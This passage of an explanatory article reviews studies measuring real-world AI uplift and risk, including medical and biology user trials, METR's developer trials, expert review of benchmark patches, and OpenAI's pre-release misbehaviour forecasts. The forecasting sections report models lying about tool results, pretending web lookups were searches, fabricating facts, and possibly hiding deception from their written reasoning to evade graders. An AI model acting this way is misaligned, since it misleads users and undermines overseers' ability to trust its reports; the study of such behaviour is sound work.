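| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people using them did so in under 34.5% of their final answers. The control group did significantly better, with odds of naming one 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases and their users in under 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Uplift was therefore negative for naming a condition and close to zero for deciding what to do.

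#### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant began by giving the model only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

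More was lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. The models named a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but participants named one in about half as many answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance.

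The trial's scoring of conditions may exaggerate this second loss. A list counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants gave shorter lists than the models did. List length can't explain the result for the course of action, where everyone gave exactly one answer. The gap between models and users was smaller there, about 12 points, but using the models still didn't measurably help people.

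#### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For each model and scenario, they compared accuracy on the matching questions with the participants' results and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

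The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and asked another model for advice. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

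When the task was to choose an action, scenarios that were 10 points easier for simulated patients were only 2 to 3 points easier for people. When the task was to name conditions, there was no relation between the two. If simulated patients were a good guide, the difference for people would also be about 10 points. Each estimate is based on just ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of the intervals are well below 10 points.

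In these comparisons, exam scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. The trial had only three models, so it cannot show whether models with higher exam scores help people more. Command R+ did worst when given the whole scenario but named a relevant condition most often in conversation, though the intervals overlap.

A simulation can be more informative if it reproduces something that real patients do. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report, describes a 2026 British study of five free chatbots and seven fictional patients with signs of sleep apnoea. The chatbots kept recommending a medical assessment in all 350 conversations in which the patient accepted advice, but in only 225 of the 350 in which the patient played down the same symptoms and resisted. A test with only cooperative patients would have given the chatbots a perfect score. But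 the researchers had to think of simulating a resistant patient, and a trial with real people can reveal habits that nobody thought to simulate.

### Two biology studies with different results

Biosecurity researchers want to know whether models let novices do work that used to require training. Two studies from early 2026 had very different results with models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

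Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 novices answer questions or write code for eight biology benchmarks. All the work was done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. If accuracy without a model had been 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, a factor of only 1.6. The increase is large in either case, but most of the answers people gave with the model were still wrong.

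Only part of the study was a randomized trial. The 47 participants with a technical background worked on two benchmarks and were randomly assigned to work with or without models. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions from the other six benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person's results in the two conditions makes differences in ability matter less, but ten people are a small sample of novices.

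Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The experts had no access to models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model knows more than an expert with the same time and tools.

Models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices would have scored higher by copying that model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, assisted novices did better, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%. But Zhang and colleagues report that a few participants found questions from that benchmark posted online, which may have helped them.

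#### The trial in a physical laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how models affect novices' hands-on work in biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

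The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it, and the difference was not significant. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant. The clearest was in the cell culture task, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059).

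Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a lower chance of success and more than double the chance. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. People with access to AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 recorded steps.

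The comparable figures from the two studies are therefore about 3.4 and 1.4, rather than 4.16 and 1.4. The gap is still wide, and differences between the models can explain little of it. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for correct answers and working code, which a model can produce directly. In the laboratory study, participants had to understand the model's advice, notice when it was wrong and carry it out.

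#### What the laboratory trial leaves open

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core sequence, or about 14 and 31 people. With five finishers in the internet group, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed a doubling almost two times in three. A doubling would have meant nine or ten finishers with models instead of five. The result counts against a very large effect on the main outcome, but a doubling remains possible.

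The role of hands-on skill is also uncertain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that demonstrations convey some skills better than text. But cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on skills usually learned from a mentor, was easier than they expected for both groups. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and had people do the tasks separately, so the trial can't show whether a novice could organise and complete a whole project.

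The models available to participants changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 in August 2025, with about two weeks left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. The result is therefore an average over several models and provides little evidence about later ones, especially those with specialised biology tools.

User training could matter as well. Everyone had four hours of general training in using models before the trial, yet 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. People who used models more were not significantly more successful in the cell culture task, but skilled use could still help, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help. To test whether more training improves results, a trial would have to randomly assign some participants to longer training.

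### Experienced software developers

Novices may lack the knowledge to judge a model's advice, but experts can also fail to benefit. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

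The developers listed the tasks before learning whether they could use AI, so they could not inflate the result by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that would have taken two hours without it took about 23 minutes longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

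Around the same time, METR (2025) reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, about as long as the tasks in this trial. The two findings are compatible. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, while these developers already knew theirs in detail. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The projects also had higher standards than a typical benchmark. In early tests, an agent working alone often got the code's main function right but left out documentation or tests that the project required.

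Three workplace trials gave a more positive result. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on a paper that combined them, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers with an AI tool that suggested code completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. This fits with METR's finding that AI adds less when developers already know a project. But the number of completed tasks can also rise because people divide their work differently, a problem Becker and colleagues avoided by fixing the tasks in advance.

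The developers mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time, which is a reason to be careful with surveys. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and nearly everyone who uses them for health finds the information at least somewhat helpful. These users can't observe how well they would have done with a search engine. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

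### METR's follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but consider them unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
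| Returning developers, from August 2025 (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. According to METR (2026), a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers choosier.

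A trial understates uplift if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all tasks take equally long without AI. AI then saves about 17% of the developer's total time. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a fifth of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 10%. If the developer withholds all of them, the measured saving is zero.

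METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than the table shows. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further, saying the new data suggest that recent models materially speed developers up. Selection and the interviews make this plausible, but both new intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish it. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

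### Whether newer models and trained users would change the results

These trials mostly tested models that are now old. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, sixteen months before publication. The change from +19% to −18% among METR's returning developers supports the objection that such results quickly become outdated. The intervals overlap slightly, and the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who did not, but the 2025 figure is not a reliable guide to how current coding agents affect these developers.

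The objection is weaker for the medical trial. The models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap. A newer model would have to ask better questions, give clearer advice and persuade people to follow it. Some newer systems may well do these things. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of AMIE, a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and history. Clinicians watched its conversations with 98 real patients in 2025 and never had to stop one for safety reasons. But the study as reported had no control group, so it does not show that patients understood their condition better than they would have without the chatbot.

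Whether testing untrained users is a flaw depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Members of the public aren't trained before they ask a chatbot about a headache, so the medical trial tested the right people. Someone planning to misuse biology might practise for months, so Hong and colleagues' trial could understate what a more skilled user would achieve, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same for computer-based tasks, because novices who knew when to trust the models could have scored higher.

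In METR's first trial, developers who had experience with Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with 16 developers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

Researchers can keep trials more current by comparing two models instead of one model with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November as a lightly reviewed note, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to agree to work without AI, and because the task was fixed, participants couldn't hold back the work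 where AI helps most.

The 1.8 measures how much more one model helps than another, not how much either helps compared with no AI. A company whose safety policy depends on uplift over ordinary internet access would still need a comparison with the internet alone. It could run that trial once with the older model, then compare each new model with the older one on the same task and with similar users.

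## Comparing scores with expert review and with released systems

Randomized trials are slow, and most need people who are willing to work without the model. Researchers can also check a score against practice without running a trial. They can show a model's finished work to the people who would normally accept or reject it, or they can forecast how often a new model will misbehave and compare that with how often it does after release.

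### The same patches judged twice

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified kept the model, the harness and the patch fixed and changed only the grader. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 of these patches much as they would any proposed change. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

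Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests reject valid patches. These 31 covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. METR therefore counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject.

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the standard for good work and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a raw 34% counts as 50%. This adjustment is correct if maintainers reject about a third of good patches at random and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted figure is too high. Because of chance in a sample of only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate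 could also be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a raw 34% could count as anything from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

The table shows how far the test results exceed the maintainers' acceptance rates, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Analysis | Average gap | Difference in yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, all five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
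| Unadjusted, all five models | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |

The average gap of 24 points is far too large to be chance. In the middle of the scale, it is about 1 in log-odds, the same as the difference between models A and B in the example at the start. The evidence that models improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard is weak. The adjusted difference of 9.6 points a year is less than twice its standard error, shrinks to 4.1 when METR keeps only the models that led when they came out, and is reversed on scikit-learn, one of the three projects. The unadjusted difference looks more certain, but part of it arises because maintainers reject some good patches. If they accept only 68% of good patches, their acceptance rate rises by only 0.68 points for each one-point increase in the share of patches that are good.

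The maintainers also gave reasons for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the fault, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of its attempts now failed on code quality alone. That is still progress for a user, who can tidy a working patch more easily than repair a wrong one, but a count of accepted patches does not include this improvement.

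Each model had only one attempt, so the study measures how often a first draft is acceptable, not what the model could write after feedback. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the review was less strict than a real one in that respect. METR thinks the gap between the benchmark scores and the maintainers' reviews makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial with developers slightly less surprising.

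### Two tests of paid work

Some newer benchmarks use expert judgement from the start. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, draws on the work of people in 44 occupations who have an average of 14 years' experience. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers, each with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In both benchmarks, people compare the model's work with a professional's.

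| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 240, mostly real past projects |
| Typical output | Text and office files | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls a tie | The work is at least as good as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
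| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The last row compares results from a single model, though it ran at a higher reasoning setting on GDPval and the harnesses differed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best results in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval (60% wins and 14% ties), by GPT-5.2 Pro, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, by Claude Opus 4.6. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best Remote Labor Index result to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

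#### Why the results differ so much

Brand and Burnham suggest that models do worse on the Remote Labor Index because its projects take people longer and because models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text. Later results count against the explanation based on project length. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding projects that take people hours. METR's time-horizon method depends on success rates falling as tasks get longer, so it does not work for this benchmark.

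The kind of output is a better explanation. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The last two resemble the research and writing that make up most of GDPval. Among the failures, 45.6% involved poor quality, 35.7% incomplete work and 17.6% technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some projects failed in more than one way.

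The graders' instructions may also contribute. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two pieces of work, while a Remote Labor Index grader decides whether a client would accept the work submitted. A polished report with a wrong figure could win on GDPval and fail on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how much graders on either benchmark judge work as paying customers would, rather than by its appearance.

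The harness limited models' performance in the first round of the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham report that models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The developers then extended the time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the poor set-up was not the main reason for the low scores. By July, each model had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the model's work until the agent approved it or the budget ran out.

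The rise from 4% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better setting. Fable 5 is easier to compare with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, because both ran in the same harness. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while Opus 4.8 had $50. The Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text, and it chose both limits so that most projects would finish within them.

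#### Reading 74% and 15.8%

The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals for these scores. A score of 15.8% is about 38 of 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the rate for all such work could plausibly be from 12% to 21%, which is well above the 2.5% at launch. But GPT-5.5, at 6.25%, and Opus 4.8, at 8.33%, are only five projects apart, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

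Scale Labs also reports that the graders, working in groups of three, agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they agree on which projects succeeded, because at launch the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of them. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them, nearly always because both rejected them.

Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. In both benchmarks, the model gets all its instructions at once and submits the result without asking the client anything. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork and excludes projects that need contact with the client. Its 15.8% is a share of projects rather than of the money paid for them. The median project cost $200 and the average was $633, so a model that succeeded mainly on cheap projects would earn a much smaller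 share of the money. Brand and Burnham expect that even with near-perfect scores, people would delegate more and spend more time checking, rather than whole jobs disappearing.

Epoch AI has tested models on some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a marking guide based on the standards for staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Similar models can therefore look very different depending on whether reviewers give partial credit or decide whether to accept the work. For example, a design that meets two thirds of the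 requirements may still be unusable if the unmet requirements include the text.

### Replacing the human graders with a model

Expert review is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens both pieces of work in the relevant programs and decides whether a client would accept the model's version. The developers tuned its threshold on four earlier models so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human graders', then applied it to two newer models.

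| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90) but accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as people did. A bathroom redesign by GPT-5.5 suggests why. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file itself, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. GDPval's automatic grader has a milder version of the problem. It agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

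The AI judge was calibrated for one set of models and badly wrong for the next, although the tasks had not changed, so correction factors in general may not carry over to new models. Someone who halves every SWE-bench Verified score because of METR's study assumes that a ratio measured on five models from 2024 and 2025 also holds for later ones. The gap between scores and expert review could narrow if newer models write cleaner code, or widen if they become better at passing tests without fixing the fault.

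### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

A developer can forecast how a model will behave in use and then check the forecast against what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatGPT at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecasting how often a new model would misbehave, for example by inventing facts or writing hateful content.

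The method starts with real conversations between users and the previous model, with identifying details removed. If a user asked for help with a tax form and then asked a follow-up question, the researchers delete everything after the follow-up question and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, which is itself a language model, checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. If it finds 20 cases in 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

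OpenAI's usual safety tests include difficult prompts, taken from real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Because the developers chose these prompts for being hard, the failure rate on them doesn't measure how often a model fails in everyday use. Random openings from real conversations avoid this problem. They also look like ordinary use, so they trigger far less evaluation awareness.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine mostly concern deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about a tool's results.

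#### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The difficult prompts cover nine of the categories, so three changes of model give 27 cases for comparing the two methods. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%). The difficult prompts did so in seven (54%), all of which simulation also got right.

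Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had produced any on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, extremist content appeared in at most 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so these three cases rest on few conversations.

The 92% applies only to behaviours whose rates turned out to change substantially, and nobody knows which those are before the release. Across all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%). The accuracy of a new forecast will probably be closer to these lower figures.

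#### Predicting the rate

Williams and colleagues also compared predicted and real rates for all 20 categories in three releases. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This scale suits the data because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and being off by a factor of two is equally bad anywhere in that range.

A high correlation is easy to get when some behaviours are always common and others always rare. Correlation also doesn't reflect errors that affect every forecast equally, so doubling all the forecasts would not change it. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulated and real rates, compared with about 0.87 when the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, are used as the forecast. A better test is therefore whether simulation forecasts the real rates better than assuming they will stay the same as the previous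 model's.

### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, simulation did not beat that assumption overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was slightly larger (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that simulation is better). The table shows two of its successes and its two worst failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
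|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The behaviour was about 21 times as common as forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

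To compare the two sets of forecasts, they had chosen a proper scoring rule in advance. For each category, the penalty is

−[k log(p) + (n − k) log(1 − p)] / n,

where p is the predicted rate, n is the number of real replies checked and k is how many of them show the behaviour. The penalty is smaller when the forecast made the observed count more likely. Being wrong by a given factor costs about a hundred times as much for a behaviour with a rate of 300 per 100,000 as for one with a rate of 3. A few common behaviours therefore dominate the average. Simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and won heavily on lying about tools, while the other 17 categories almost cancelled out.

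Simulation did better where behaviour changed more. Its forecast was closer to the real rate, measured as a ratio, than the previous rate was for eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This is partly inevitable, since the previous rate must be a good forecast when little changes. The result still suggests using simulation to look for large changes and relying on the previous rate where it predicts small ones.

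Simulation compared more favourably with difficult prompts. It gave the better rate for six of nine categories, and the difference in average penalty was just significant (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues do not count this as a confirmed prediction, because after seeing the results they corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore could not have fitted the forecasts to the results. However, the main analysis uses the April forecasts, which were not available when OpenAI decided to release the model. The March forecasts did not beat the previous rates either (p = 0.64).

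### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT, or because users' conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / forecast).

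In the first factor, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so a difference must come from the environment, such as a search tool that works differently in the simulation. In the second factor, only the conversations differ.

A forecast can be good overall even when both of its components are bad, because their errors can cancel. Suppose the environment makes a behaviour look ten times rarer than it is. If the old conversations make it look twice as common as it is, the errors partly cancel and the forecast is five times too low. If they instead make it look half as common as it is, the errors compound and the forecast is 20 times too low.

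The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment alone must account for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since replaced it. That makes better forecasts plausible, but only a forecast for a later model can show whether the change worked. The split can't correct a forecast in advance, because it requires conversations that exist only after the release.

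The second source of error may be easier to reduce. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, perhaps because OpenAI also adjusted the model's instructions during that time. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore help.

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate in 63.9% of cases, which is better than chance but a poor basis for decisions about any single behaviour.

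### Why accurate rates do not measure ability

The rate of a behaviour in real conversations depends on what users ask as well as on the model:

rate = share of conversations that invite the behaviour × chance that the model then does it.

Suppose a user asks for help with a violent crime in one conversation in 10,000, and the model helps in a fifth of those cases. The rate is 2 per 100,000 conversations. A model that always helped would have the same rate if users asked in only one conversation in 50,000, even though it is five times as likely to help when asked. A model with a dangerous ability that nobody requests would have a rate of zero. The rate also doesn't show whether the help would work, because the grader checks for compliance and does not test the instructions.

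A correct forecast also doesn't prove that the rate itself is right, because the same grader marks the simulated and the real replies. If it overlooks half of the lies in both, the forecast will match the later count, and both will be half the true rate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but for some categories, such as fabricated facts, these graders depend on the model's written reasoning. If a model learned to leave evidence of deception out of that reasoning, it would appear to improve.

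The forecasts by Williams and colleagues complement expert review because they estimate how often a model does something in use, though not how well. METR's maintainers judged the quality of the work but could not say how often users would ask for such work.

### Rare events and unfamiliar uses

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations.

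The study's search for new kinds of misbehaviour had a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, but it could only rule out behaviours more frequent than about 3 per 100,000. In a service that gives 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times a day. The result also depends on the automated search detecting every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is one retrospective case, in which the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

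Researchers could look for rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for their true frequency. If one conversation in 1,000 is risky, they could simulate only those and divide the failure rate by 1,000. This works only if they can recognise the risky conversations and failures in other conversations are negligible.

Old conversations are a poor guide to uses that did not exist at the time. For example, a new model might have a tool for sending payments, which no earlier user could have asked a model to do. The study also leaves out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and anyone who attached a file, so its forecasts may not hold for them even when the model has no new abilities.

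Agents pose a further difficulty because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses in coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, another model that compared real and simulated work mistook the simulation for real work only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original records, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The records help less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast based on the old model's behaviour would be least useful.

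## From a score to a level of risk

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a model would misbehave in use, but not how much damage would follow. A developer or regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know both. Suppose a model does very well on a cybersecurity benchmark. For that ability to cause harm, a criminal has to get access to the model and past its safeguards. The model may help with only one part of the crime, so the criminal would have to do the rest. The victims may have defences that stop the attack, or backups that keep the loss small.

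Risk analysts often combine these conditions in a product:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

A cybersecurity benchmark mainly helps estimate an attack's chance of success. A more capable model could also change the other factors, such as the number of attackers, by attracting people who could not have carried out an attack before. Because the factors multiply, doubling the number of attackers raises the expected harm as much as doubling their chance of success.

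### What experts infer from a Cybench result

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how a benchmark result changes one of these numbers. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage risks from AI. They used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from computer security competitions. Each puzzle has a first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

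The researchers chose five puzzles with first-solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest puzzle a language model could solve. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model would succeed at creating and deploying malicious software, one step of an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the chance at 25% without a model.

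Of the 20 experts the researchers invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end of a two-hour online workshop. They worked in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The table shows the average of the final individual estimates in each group.

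| First-solve time of the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
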